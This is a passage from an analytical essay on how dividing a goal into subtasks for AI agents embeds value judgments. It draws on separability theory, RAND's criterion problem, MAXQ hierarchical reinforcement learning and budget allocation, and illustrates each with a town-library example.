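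The sessions organiser could instead guess what the other executor will do. If *p* is the probability of evening opening, a 7 p.m. session is worth 8*p* on average and a 4 p.m. session is worth 10(1 − *p*), so the organiser should choose 7 p.m. if *p* is greater than 5/9. The organiser can't estimate *p* by researching what children enjoy, because *p* depends on the other executor's decision.

Checking each subtask separately won't necessarily reveal a problem either. Suppose the library has settled on evening opening with sessions at 7 p.m., which is worth 8. The value falls to 0 if the organiser alone moves the sessions to 4 p.m., or if the other executor alone switches to day opening. Each executor can truthfully report that no change within their own subtask would help, although the town could get 10 if both changed at once.

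The town could coordinate the two executors by settling the opening hours first and telling the organiser. The organiser would then only have to match them, but whoever settles the hours would be choosing between 10 and 8. The town could also merge the two choices into a single subtask with four possible results. The merged subtask might be separable from the book order, but its executor's "local" preferences would then include the comparison between 10 and 8. Finally, the town could coordinate everyone with a standing rule that the library never opens after 6 p.m., which would settle the comparison in advance.

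That comparison is a value judgment. Suppose both towns in the earlier example accept a forecast that day opening with 4 p.m. sessions would bring 100 visits a week from families who are free in the afternoon, and that evening opening with 7 p.m. sessions would bring 80 from people who work by day, including working parents with their children. One town counts every visit equally and awards a point for every ten, which gives the 10 and 8 in the table. The other town thinks people who work by day have been neglected and counts each of their visits as one and a half. Its scores are 10 and 12, so it prefers evening opening. Anyone who writes a rule to coordinate the two subtasks is choosing between these groups, even if they only mean to avoid a clash in the timetable.

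Some dependencies are easier to handle because they run in only one direction. The right picture books may depend on which children's sessions take place, while the ranking of sessions doesn't depend on which books are on the shelves. The town can then plan the sessions first and pass the plan to the book buyer. Blackorby and colleagues call such structures *recursive*. In the weakest version, a group's manager can spend its budget well if they know the prices and spending of that group and of the groups it depends on. Blackorby and colleagues consider this a rather weak form of decentralisation because the manager still needs information from outside the group.

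A similar arrangement can work very well for AI systems when the task has a definite answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps, with one call to a language model for each. The program extracts an action from each response, along with the information needed for the next call, so the model can do each step without seeing most of the task. Splitting creates a million chances to fail, but it also makes each step small enough for efficient error correction. However, the task has a specified output, so no step requires the model to weigh one group of people against another.

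### Does a finer split help?

Smaller subtasks aren't always easier to carry out on local preferences, because every new boundary adds another assumption that one choice doesn't depend on another. A single executor choosing both picture books and novels can let each choice depend on the other in any way, but if two executors choose them separately, the ranking of picture books mustn't depend on the novels.

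*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) uses a measure called the Area to compare how much room different assumptions leave for possible patterns of choice. With 24 goods in three groups of eight, the Area under weak separability is at most 0.73. With the same goods in six groups of four, it is at most 0.07. These are upper bounds because the calculation checks only some of the conditions that weak separability imposes. The figures come from a model of consumer choice, not from library projects, but they suggest that a fine split is compatible with far fewer kinds of preferences than a coarse one.

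Similarly, *The Horizon Gap* reports that agent systems that split tasks more aggressively do not always do better, because an elaborate split can give guidance for a step that doesn't match what the step needs when the system carries it out. The right amount of splitting therefore depends on how uncertain the task is.

It is also hard to confirm that a split is safe. *Testing for separability is hard* (2014) notes that economists assume separability almost everywhere and hardly ever test it. It proves that deciding whether a set of purchases is consistent with separable preferences is *NP-complete*, which means no known method stays practical for every large data set. The 2026 paper still reports no known fast test for weak separability.

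The town can still use the condition, because it has only a few subtasks and can answer questions. Someone could ask the council whether its ranking of two book orders would change if the children's programme were cancelled. If the ranking would change, the subtask isn't separable. An unchanged ranking would be only weak evidence that the subtask is separable, since it would cover just one pair of orders and one change in the rest of the project.

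### Principals who care about the worst case

Even when the total score is the sum of the subtasks' scores, a split can fail because of the principal's attitude to risk. Danskin (1966) showed this in *On Suboptimization* for problems of dividing a fixed resource among several systems.

Danskin starts with a pure maximum problem, in which the total return is *F*(*x*) + *G*(*ξ*), where *x* and *ξ* are the allocations within two groups of systems. (His *F* is the return from one group, not the function that combines scores.) If the best overall plan gives the first group an amount *a* of the resource, it must also make the best use of *a* within that group, because a better use would increase the total. So a planner can find the best use of every possible amount within each group, then compare the ways of dividing the resource between the groups. The same method works for games between two opponents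 if each has a single plan that remains best when the other side knows it.

It can fail for *max-min* problems, where one side commits to an allocation and the opponent sees it and responds as harmfully as possible. The first side wants the allocation that leaves it best off after that response. In Danskin's example, each side divides one unit among three systems. The first side does best by allocating 0.465 to system 1, nothing to system 2 and 0.535 to system 3. The opponent responds by allocating 0.615 to system 1, nothing to system 2 and 0.385 to system 3.

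Danskin then takes systems 1 and 2 alone, with 0.465 for the first side and 0.615 for the opponent. The first side's best allocation is now 0.434 to system 1 and 0.031 to system 2. If splitting worked, the best allocation would again be everything to system 1. The answers differ because in the smaller problem the opponent can use its 0.615 only on these two systems, while in the full problem it can respond by moving resources to or from system 3. Danskin concludes that all three systems have to be considered together.

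A principal who wants the best worst case is in a similar position, with bad luck as the opponent. Suppose the town doesn't know whether the winter will be mild or so hard that people stay at home. The book buyer can place a mixed order of printed and electronic books, or order only printed books. The sessions organiser can run a mixed programme, or stream every session online. Each choice has a score for each kind of winter, and the town adds the two scores together:

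| | Mild winter | Hard winter |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed book order | 3 | 3 |
| Printed books only | 8 | 1 |
| Mixed sessions | 3 | 3 |
| Streamed sessions only | 1 | 8 |

If both executors guard against their own worst case, each picks the mixed option, because its worst score is 3 rather than 1. The project then scores 6 in either winter. Printed books with streamed sessions would score 9 in either winter, because each choice makes up for the other's weakness, but neither executor can reach that score by switching alone. Printed books with mixed sessions would score 11 in a mild winter but only 4 in a hard one, which is worse than 6 for a town that cares about the worst case. The better book order therefore depends on the choice of sessions, so separability fails.

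Now suppose the town thinks the two winters are equally likely and cares only about the average. The buyer picks printed books, which average 4.5, over the mixed order, which averages 3. The organiser picks streamed sessions for the same reason, and the town gets its 9 without any coordination. The options and scores haven't changed, so whether the split works here depends entirely on the town's attitude to risk, which is a value judgment.

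Less extreme caution can also cause problems. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure used by banking regulators, is the average result over some fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth. Researchers had proposed a way to optimise CVaR one stage at a time while tracking the current level of risk. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that this method can miss the best plan, even though the underlying formula correctly evaluates a fixed plan. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) investigates the cause and recommends training a separate policy for each level of caution.

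### Weak links and long projects

In practice, few subtasks are completely independent, which would be a problem for the whole approach if every slight connection between them mattered. The social scientist Herbert Simon developed a theory of when people can safely ignore weak connections. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible.

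*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Inside, good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies a lot from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms can still differ greatly. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

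Simon concludes that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves approximately independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. Once the temperature within each room of a building has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

The mathematics behind this comes from *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961), which represents such a system as a set of independent parts plus a smaller system with one variable for each part. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) later showed how the accuracy of this approximation depends partly on the strength of the strongest link between the parts.

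Time matters so much because heat keeps passing through the wall between two rooms. Suppose the rooms start 20 degrees apart and the gap shrinks by 2% each hour. After three hours they are still almost 19 degrees apart, so anyone working in one room can ignore the other. After ten days the gap is less than a fifth of a degree, even though the wall insulates as well as it did at the start.

Simon's theory is about how the parts of a system behave, while separability is about how a principal ranks results. The two are connected because the value of a book order depends on who reads the books. Suppose that each month the children's sessions persuade 2% of the families who don't yet use the library to start. The book buyer can ignore this change after one month, but after a year more than a fifth of those families will have started using the library, and a ranking of book orders that was right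 in January may be wrong by December.

If subtasks affect each other in the long run only through aggregates, the book buyer doesn't need to follow every detail of the children's programme. A monthly count of new families might be enough, just as a single thermometer is enough for each room. A long project could then keep most of the benefits of being split if its executors exchanged a few numbers often enough.

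But somebody has to know which numbers to exchange. Simon thinks that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature and that formal organisations tend to have this structure, since people mostly deal with colleagues in their own department. He also suggests that complex systems without this structure may largely escape our notice and understanding. So a planner could think two subtasks are almost independent because nobody has noticed the link between them. A weak link can also matter a lot to the principal. For example, the late evenings might take only a few staff hours from the children's sessions, but if those hours belonged to the one librarian who can teach a struggling child to read, the town might care more about losing them than about the rest of the timetable.

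These problems grow with the length of the project, and an open-ended goal has no natural end. The town has money for one year, but it wants the library to serve it better after that too. In five years, some of the children from the Saturday sessions will be teenagers, and what they want to read will depend partly on how those sessions went.

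## What does the choice of subtasks already decide?

Whoever chooses the subtasks decides which aims get one, what counts as success in each, and which options the order of work rules out. An executor can do a separable subtask well without knowing about the rest of the project, but these decisions have been made before the executor starts.

Soon after the Second World War, American military analysts faced the problem of defining success. They advised commanders on narrow questions, such as how to arrange the ships in a convoy, and some noticed that a perfect answer to one could harm the war effort.

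### The criterion problem

These analysts worked in operations research, which uses scientific methods to help people choose among ways to reach their goals. Charles Hitch headed the economics division of RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that his colleagues neglected the criterion, the test they used to judge which option was better. He wrote that they usually took the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or tried several and compromised among the results. In his view, using the wrong criterion meant answering the wrong question. RAND's economists came to call this the *criterion problem*.

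In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953), Roland McKean, another RAND economist, explained why the problem is so hard to avoid. A firm might want to maximise its profits over many years, but nobody can calculate how each delivery route will affect them. The delivery department therefore needs a stand-in, such as the lowest cost of reaching every customer within 48 hours. McKean used the term *sub-optimisation* for choices that anyone below the top level makes among a narrow range of options. A sales department might maximise sales per dollar of selling costs, and a foreman might minimise the number of rejected parts. Both could improve their own figures while the firm's profits fell.

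Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, gave the example of warships that protect a convoy by forming a screen around the merchant ships. An analyst comparing different screens might judge them by the probability of keeping enemy submarines out, but the navy could get a perfect score by keeping all its ships in harbour. If the analyst adds a rule that the ships must sail, the best answer is probably an extremely dense screen. The navy could then form only a few screens, and might not be able to move enough shipping across the Atlantic.

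As an invented example, suppose a navy has 60 escorts, and merchant ships sail in convoys of 50. With six escorts per convoy, ten convoys can sail, and submarines sink 50 of the 500 merchant ships. With twenty, only three convoys can sail, and submarines sink 3 of the 150. The larger escort cuts the loss rate from 10% to 2%, but 147 merchant ships arrive instead of 450.

*ASW Part II*, a US Navy report on the Second World War, describes antisubmarine warfare as merely a means of keeping the ocean usable for transport. It notes that convoys could avoid submarines by sailing around their known positions, but the detours would slow the ships down, so the submarines would achieve something without attacking.

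Any navy with an army to supply would reject the harbour solution, so rejecting it takes no value judgment. Choosing between the two screens requires one, because the lighter screen delivers about three times as much cargo but loses 47 more ships, many of them with their crews. Two governments that agreed on every number could still differ on whether the cargo was worth the losses. A better criterion would prevent an obvious mistake, but whoever wrote it would have to weigh supplies against sailors' lives.

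Hitch concluded from the example that criteria for low-level problems must be consistent with higher-level ones, and that analysts should beware of any criterion they have to keep adding rules to in order to avoid absurd results. A town that judged its lending desk by how few books went missing would soon need such rules, because the desk could do best by lending nothing.

He thought analysts could cut their problems down to a workable size, because they could recognise the general features of the larger problem of the war without solving it in all its complexity. Similarly, a planner who splits up a big goal has to understand the higher aim well enough to choose good criteria, but may not need a complete account of it.

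A criterion can fail even when it includes both benefits and costs. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, quotes McKean's 1964 example of two bombing systems. One destroys 10 targets and costs $1 billion, while the other destroys 200 targets and costs $50 billion. The first destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second only 4, so an analyst who maximises targets per dollar will choose the first. McKean objected that such a small force might invite a war and then lose it.

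Sometimes analysts find the right criterion only after they have done much of the work. Watts describes a study that began with the Air Force wanting to know which overseas sites were best for its bombers, in terms of terrain, climate and so on. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, realised that overseas bases would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces grew. He and his colleagues eventually asked whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back. By that test, the best plan was to keep the bombers in the United States and use overseas bases only for refuelling.

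The Air Force could have split its original request into subtasks on the first day, with one team for terrain, another for climate and a third for building costs. Each team could then have done its job well without anyone asking whether the bombers would survive.

### Which aims get a subtask

The town can split the library goal by service (books, opening hours and children's sessions) or by group of residents (teenagers, pensioners and people who have never visited). Both plans can include the same measures, such as large-print books for pensioners and late evenings for people who have never visited, and both can cost $100,000.

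Under the service plan, nobody is responsible for people who have never visited. The late evenings might attract some of them, but all three executors can succeed at their subtasks even if the only evening visitors are regulars who used to come in the afternoon. Under the resident plan, somebody has a budget for attracting new people and must report whether they came. But toddlers lose their Saturday sessions because no subtask is for them.

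Two towns could accept the same forecast of who would benefit from each plan and still choose different plans. That choice is therefore a value judgment, and a town makes it before anyone sets a budget for any subtask.

Other work may still advance an aim that has no subtask as a side effect, but no one is responsible for defending that aim when something goes wrong. If the evening opening hours prove expensive, the executor in charge of them will look for savings elsewhere, and could cut the poster campaign that was bringing in new people.

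McKean raised the same issue about government budgets. Some reformers wanted "performance budgets", which group spending by function and estimate what each amount would achieve. McKean asked which functions a government should use, and concluded that nobody could draw up a helpful breakdown without considerable insight into the higher-level criteria, because knowing how to judge each function separately isn't enough to choose the functions.

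A split can also hide options that serve several aims at once. Hitch discussed this problem in antisubmarine formations, which are used for both attack and defence. He thought an analyst should certainly not find the best formation for each use separately and then somehow combine the two. He recommended a criterion that covered both uses or, failing that, an imaginative search for a formation that did nearly as well as possible on both. That search might lead the analyst to invent a formation that wasn't among the original options. In the library, a storytelling evening at which parents could borrow books would serve readers, workers and children together, but three executors with separate subtasks might never think of it.

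### What counts as success

Suppose both towns decide to run children's sessions. One judges them by total attendance, and the other by how many children who were behind in reading in January have caught up by December.

A competent executor in the first town might book puppet shows and fill the room with sixty children every Saturday. A competent executor in the second, with the same budget, might work with the same six children each week. Each would do badly by the other town's test, even if they agreed on exactly what each programme does for children.

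The two tests therefore reflect different views about what the sessions are for, though an executor can follow either without holding any view on that.

McKean thought analysts usually had to make this choice themselves. Clients could describe their general objectives, but nobody was going to hand the analyst an appropriate criterion "on a platter". Likewise, when a town asks an AI agent to plan a better library, it has described a general objective, and the agent still has to work out what would count as a successful Saturday morning.

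### Perfect subtasks, imperfect whole

Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this problem. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns how to act from rewards and penalties. In *hierarchical* reinforcement learning, it learns to do several subtasks and combine them. Dietterich (2000) presented one such method, MAXQ, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

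A human programmer chooses the hierarchy of subtasks. For each subtask, the programmer specifies which actions the program may take and when the subtask ends, and assigns each possible end state a number for how desirable it is. Dietterich calls this number a *pseudo-reward* because the program uses it only for learning and it isn't part of the reward for the overall task.

A *policy* is a rule that determines what to do in every situation. Dietterich distinguishes two ways in which a policy for the whole hierarchy can be optimal:

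- It is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that are consistent with the hierarchy.
- It is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks below it.

A hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible one, since the hierarchy can rule out good policies. A recursively optimal policy can be even worse. Dietterich shows this with a robot that starts in the left-hand room of a small maze and must reach a goal in the right-hand one. Two doors connect the rooms, and the robot loses one point for every move. The programmer splits the problem into leaving the left room and then reaching the goal. The programmer treats both doors as equally good exits and gives each a pseudo-reward of 0.

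The goal is 2 moves from the upper exit and 6 moves from the lower one. Suppose the robot starts 3 moves from the lower exit and 5 moves from the upper one:

| | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Upper door | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The best policy for leaving the room is to take the lower door, because it is closer. The best policy in the right-hand room is to walk straight to the goal. The robot follows both policies perfectly and takes 9 moves, although it could have reached the goal in 7 without violating the hierarchy.

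Dietterich also explains how to fix this. If the programmer changes the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, the upper door scores −5 − 2 = −7 and the lower door scores −3 − 6 = −9. The robot then chooses the upper door, even though its subtask is still only to leave the room. In general, if the programmer guesses the right values for the end states, and the robot can use all its basic actions within the subtask, solving each subtask optimally also gives the best policy for the hierarchy.

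Those values are hard to know here because they depend on what happens in the other room. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and revises them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving the original problem whole. In his own experiments, he used a simpler rule that gave desirable end states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a fixed penalty, such as −100. This worked very well on the problems he tried.

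Another solution is to give the executor more context. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that a MAXQ designer can restore hierarchical optimality where it matters by adding relevant features of the situation to a subtask's parameters. For the robot, "leave the room" would become "leave the room on the way to this goal".

Dietterich still had a good reason to accept recursive optimality. It lets the program solve each subtask without considering the context in which it will use the solution, which makes subtasks easier to share and reuse. Local preferences have the same appeal. But as the maze shows, the overall solution can be worse when a subtask can end in several ways and the programmer has valued those endings wrongly.

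Small errors in defining success can do much more damage than two wasted moves. Dietterich considers a version of the maze in which the robot can also move west. Suppose the programmer counts the right-hand subtask as a success when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, much as the left-hand subtask succeeds when the robot leaves that room. From most starting points, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left-hand room, leaves it again, and repeats this forever, completing each subtask without reaching the goal. Dietterich calls the faulty definition very natural and says such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex problems.

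The right pseudo-rewards in the maze are a matter of fact, because anyone can count the moves from each exit to the goal, but the library has nothing comparable to count. Suppose the book subtask can end either with full shelves in every room or with fewer books and an empty room for children's sessions. To value these end states, the planner has to know how much the town cares about the sessions. The pseudo-reward that would let the buyer work alone therefore includes a global tradeoff between books and sessions.

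### What the order closes off

The order of subtasks determines the conditions in which each one starts, as the choice of door does for the robot. Suppose two plans for the library include the same two subtasks with the same budgets. One plan spends the whole book budget by June and starts the late evenings in July. The other starts the late evenings in January, records who comes, and orders the books in July.

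If the town buys the books first, the buyer will mostly rely on requests from people who already use the library. The late evenings might then bring in recent immigrants who want language courses, with no money left to buy them. If the town starts the late evenings first, the buyer can respond to the new visitors, but current members, including children who are learning to read that spring, will have to wait half a year for new books.

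The second plan produces more information before the town spends its money, and a planner can estimate how useful that information is likely to be. But two towns that agreed on the estimate could still disagree about whether to make current members wait for the sake of people who haven't come yet.

Holding some money until July would leave the buyer more options, but there would be fewer books to borrow in the spring.

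### Splitting until someone can check the result

A planner who worries about vague success criteria could keep splitting until every piece has a clear test. Tomašev and colleagues make this a safety requirement in their delegation framework. They call it *contract-first decomposition*: a planner may delegate a subtask only if there is a precise way to verify its outcome. The procedure works roughly like this:

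1. The planner proposes a set of subtasks.
2. For each one, it asks whether anyone available could verify the result, for example with a formal proof or an automated software test.
3. If the result would be too subjective, too costly or too complex to verify, the planner splits that subtask again.
4. It repeats this until every remaining piece matches an available method of verification.

The planner may split the goal in several ways and compare their estimated success rates, costs and durations. It then writes a specification for each subtask, including the executor's role, resource limits and how often the executor must report.

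This helps because the executor knows in advance what it has to deliver and can't simply declare that it has done well. It also prevents some of the carelessness that Hitch complained about, because the planner has to state a criterion before the work begins. For software, where a test can often check exactly what the client wants, this seems clearly better than delegating the work and arguing about the result afterwards.

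Now suppose the town wants more of its children to enjoy reading. That is too subjective to verify, so the planner splits it into choosing suitable books, finding a good storyteller and running enjoyable sessions. "Suitable", "good" and "enjoyable" are still subjective, so it splits again. After another round it might have the following pieces:

- buy 200 books from a published list of recommended titles
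- hire a storyteller with at least three years' experience
- hold forty sessions with an average attendance of fifteen
- collect feedback forms on which 80% of parents tick "my child enjoyed this"

Software could check every item on this list, but splitting the goal has left out the town's aim, which is for children to enjoy reading. The items often accompany that enjoyment, but they can also occur without it. Children might come because their parents need an hour to shop, and parents might tick the box out of politeness.

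A planner has only a few options when an aim never becomes verifiable. It can accept a measurable stand-in, as above, or leave the aim out. It can decline to delegate that part of the work, in which case someone has to do it without a contract or it doesn't get done. Finally, it can give the part to a person, which the framework allows by letting planners mark pieces for human workers.

Two towns could reasonably differ on each of these choices. One might accept the feedback forms as good enough. Another might think a programme judged by feedback forms isn't worth having, and ask an experienced librarian to watch the sessions instead. Splitting the subtask further wouldn't settle the disagreement.

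Contract-first decomposition also favours aims that can be tested. At every round, aims without an available test have to be replaced, dropped or handled separately. In a library, attendance and loans will usually stay in the plan, while a child's love of reading or a lonely pensioner's sense of being welcome may not. This can happen even if the planner has nothing against those aims. With more rounds of splitting, the final plan will increasingly reflect what is easy to check.

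Tomašev and colleagues accept that verification can fail, and note that people may disagree about subjective tasks even with precise rubrics. In their proposal, work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within a set period and puts up a bond. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. So the panel could end up making a value judgment in December that the planner tried to eliminate in January, and its members might know nothing about the town.

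They also suggest having several agents judge a result and rewarding those that agree with the majority. This may work well for factual questions, where the truth is an obvious answer to converge on. If the question is whether a storytelling session was good, the agents have a reason to predict one another's answers, and they might all judge by attendance instead.

### Writing the intention down

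Checking each subtask separately can miss a problem that appears only when somebody combines the results. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking subtasks. An agent that screens them one at a time will have trouble detecting the harm.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, include this point in their formal account of what an agent may do. A sequence of actions *a₁*, …, *aₖ* is authorised only if every *aⱼ* is authorised and a further condition *G*(*a₁*, …, *aₖ*) holds. *G* covers properties of the whole sequence, such as its order and cumulative risk. A company might let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in one workflow. Similarly, the town might let its book buyer place any order under $5,000 alone, but not ten such orders with the same supplier. No single subtask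 contains that rule, so somebody at the planning level has to write it.

Their main proposal, *intent compilation*, turns a partly specified human purpose into documents or code that people can inspect and the agent must follow. Four "contracts" specify what the request means, what evidence the agent may use, what methods it may follow and what it is authorized to do.

In their example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The first contract requires arrival before the meeting and the same cabin class unless someone approves a change. The second allows the agent to use only the current travel policy, the existing booking, and flight data less than 15 minutes old. The third allows the agent to hold a fare and requires it to release the hold if its request for approval fails. The fourth lets it act alone only on domestic trips with a fare increase of at most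 $200. If the meeting time is missing, the agent has to ask for it.

Writing all this down doesn't remove the value judgments. Two companies could agree on every fare, yet one could set the limit at $200 and the other at $500 because they value an employee's time differently. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that intent compilation "does not eliminate ambiguity; it relocates ambiguity into inspectable artifacts". They also warn that an action can be authorised under a harmful policy, and that some norms are unspoken, disputed or changing too fast to write down.

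Still, moving a judgment to where people can see it is an improvement. If the library's contract has a blank next to "how do we know children enjoy reading more?", the council can see that nobody has answered the question. Armesto and Kolb think a system should expose such missing authority instead of hiding it behind a formal rule. But contract-first decomposition could hide the same question by dividing it into questions about attendance and feedback forms.

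There is little evidence so far that intent compilation works. The proposal is conceptual, with hypotheses and a benchmark design but no experiment. Both of its authors are executives at a company that develops such systems.

There is better evidence on how people currently turn broad aims into narrow tasks. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One project aimed to improve the quality of the sales leads that a company supplied to car dealers. A program can't predict "quality" until somebody defines it, and over a series of discussions the team came to treat the task as predicting people's credit scores. Passi and Barocas found that such formulations are always negotiable, and that teams rarely work them out with ethical considerations explicitly in mind.

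Once a project like this reaches model training, the remaining work can look purely technical. An engineer can measure how accurately the model predicts credit scores without asking whether a good lead is someone with a high score, someone a particular dealer would accept, or someone who badly needs a car. Each definition would favour different customers. This choice is easy to overlook because people make it in ordinary meetings about which data are available.

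### When the split carries no value judgment

Sometimes technical facts leave only one sensible order for the subtasks. The library has to put up shelves before it can fill them, and it can't open in the evening until someone has repaired the lights. Two towns with different priorities would choose the same order, so that choice fails the test for a value judgment.

In other cases, several splits are sensible, but the principal ranks their results equally. The town could hire one painter for two rooms or a different painter for each. If the cost, quality and finishing date are the same, and nobody in the town minds which painter gets the work, the choice involves no value judgment either. The same is true of many ways to divide a computer program into modules, if users can't tell the finished programs apart and the programs are equally easy to maintain.

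The research on sub-optimisation and MAXQ partly supports this reply. Dietterich notes that the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality doesn't arise when each subtask has only one possible end state. If the maze had a single door, the shortest way out would always be part of the shortest way to the goal. McKean likewise thought that local decisions sometimes fit higher aims naturally. He thought soldiers who bought their clothes out of an allowance would tend to look after them much as the Defense Department wanted, but he was less confident about letting them buy their own rifles and hand grenades.

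Most of the choices in a long plan may well be like this. A planner who breaks a year's work into two hundred steps might make only ten or twenty choices that the town would care about, but it is hard to tell which ones. The planner can check from technical facts alone whether only one order is possible, but showing that the choice of split makes no difference also requires knowing how the town ranks the results.

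For example, painting both rooms at once might close the library for a week, while painting them one at a time might cancel the children's sessions for a month. A planner who looks only at the cost and the finished rooms would see these schedules as equivalent.

Technical necessity can also depend on an earlier choice. If the library must have 1,500 new books by the end of June and delivery takes three months, the buyer has to order them by the end of March. The March deadline follows from the delivery time only because somebody chose June. A planner who wants to know whether the March deadline depends on a value judgment has to ask why the town needed the books in June and who would have minded if they had arrived in September.

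## What does dividing money and effort among subtasks decide?

Suppose the town has chosen its three subtasks well. They are separable, so none needs a room that another is using, and every executor spends its budget as well as anyone could. The council still has to divide the $100,000 among them, and that division is the only thing it can get wrong.

### Two towns with the same local preferences

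Let *b* be a subtask's budget in thousands of dollars. Suppose the town's overall score is the sum of contributions from the three subtasks, each equal to *w* ln(*b*), where *w* is the subtask's weight and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, because raising a budget from $10,000 to $20,000 adds as much as raising it from $20,000 to $40,000. This additive form is stricter than weak separability, so it is about the most favourable case for decomposition.

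Two towns agree on all the facts, including what each amount of money would buy. They differ only in their weights:

| | Books | Opening hours | Children's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Town B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Within each subtask, the towns rank the possible results identically, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive weight doesn't change their order.

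The best budgets are very different, though. An extra $1,000 for a subtask adds about *w*/*b* to the score. If *w*/*b* were higher for one subtask than for another, moving money to the first would raise the score, so the best division makes *w*/*b* equal for all three. Since the weights add up to 1, each subtask should get a share of the money equal to its weight. Town A should spend $60,000 on books, $30,000 on opening hours and $10,000 on sessions. Town B should spend $20,000, $30,000 and $50,000 on the same three.

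If the agent gives Town B the plan it made for Town A, then by Town B's own weights the score falls by

0.2 ln(20/60) + 0.3 ln(30/30) + 0.5 ln(50/10) ≈ 0.585

Cutting every budget to a fraction *k* of its size changes the score by ln(*k*), and ln(0.56) is about −0.585. So Town B could do equally well with 56% of the money if it divided that money its own way. Getting Town A's plan is as bad for Town B as losing about 44% of its budget, even if all three executors do their jobs perfectly. The same calculation gives the other losses:

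| Books / hours / sessions | Loss to Town A | Loss to Town B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0% | 44% |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 39% | 0% |
| Equal thirds | 18% | 7% |

Local preferences don't even narrow down the choice. *Defense Planning and Organization* (Enthoven and Rowen, 1961) tests budgets for efficiency with the same Pareto criteria that Drexler proposed for plans. Those criteria don't rule out any division of the full $100,000 among the three subtasks, because more money for one means less for another. Any division that gives each subtask some money is also the best one for some possible town, one whose weights match the division.

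### How precise do the weights have to be?

Saying which subtask matters most, without giving exact weights, may not be enough for the council to divide its money well. Enthoven and Rowen, two economists at RAND, discuss a similar approach in Congress, which liked to ask the armed services for lists that ranked every project. The plan was to fund them from the top until the money ran out. Enthoven and Rowen object that extra money may be better spent on improving a project that already has funding than on the next one down. With a bigger budget, it may even make sense to drop a project and serve the same purpose in a better way.

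A priority list for the library has the same weakness, because it leaves open when to stop spending on books. "Books, then hours, then sessions" fits Town A, but it also fits a town with weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which would lose the equivalent of 11% of its budget under Town A's plan.

Roughly correct weights can be good enough. If Town A gets 55/30/15 instead of 60/30/10, it loses only about 1%. Enthoven and Rowen argue more generally that, because of diminishing returns, a planner can usually improve a neglected objective a lot by giving up a little of a favoured one. If the planner then can't decide where to stop trading, the remaining options may be so close that the choice no longer matters much.

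This is a good reason not to worry about the last thousand dollars, but it doesn't help a planner who doesn't know the weights. Such a planner might choose equal thirds as a safe compromise, which would lose Town B 7% and Town A 18%. Town B might accept that to avoid a long meeting, but Town A would probably object, and the planner can't tell which town it is working for. The argument also relies on diminishing returns. If each subtask's score rose in direct proportion to its budget, each town would do best to spend everything on its favourite subtask, and with equal thirds Town A would lose 44% and Town B 33%.

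A council can be evenly split because half its members care a great deal about the sessions and the other half about the books, so indecision doesn't always mean that the options are close.

### Can prices replace the planner?

Buyers divide a country's timber between furniture and houses without anyone deciding the split, because each looks at the price and buys until more timber isn't worth the money. Perhaps the library could also use a price to divide its budget, so that no planner would have to know the weights.

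Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz studied procedures of this kind, in which a centre adjusts prices and leaves the quantities to separate units. George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe devised another, an algorithm that divides a large planning problem among units. The centre sets prices for shared resources, each unit proposes its best plan at those prices, and the centre combines the proposals and revises the prices. Davis and Whitford (1981), in *The Generalized Hierarchical Model*, note that several researchers had seen how closely this procedure resembles decision-making in a hierarchical organisation.

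Suppose the council announces a price *p*, which is the amount of score that an executor must count as lost for every $1,000 it spends. An executor who knows the weight of its subtask will spend until *w*/*b* equals *p*, so it asks for *w*/*p*. In Town A, this could go as follows:

1. The council tries a price of 0.02. The executors ask for $30,000, $15,000 and $5,000, which would leave half the money unspent.
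2. The council lowers the price to 0.005. The requests rise to $120,000, $60,000 and $20,000, which is twice what the town has.
3. The council tries 0.01. The executors ask for $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000.

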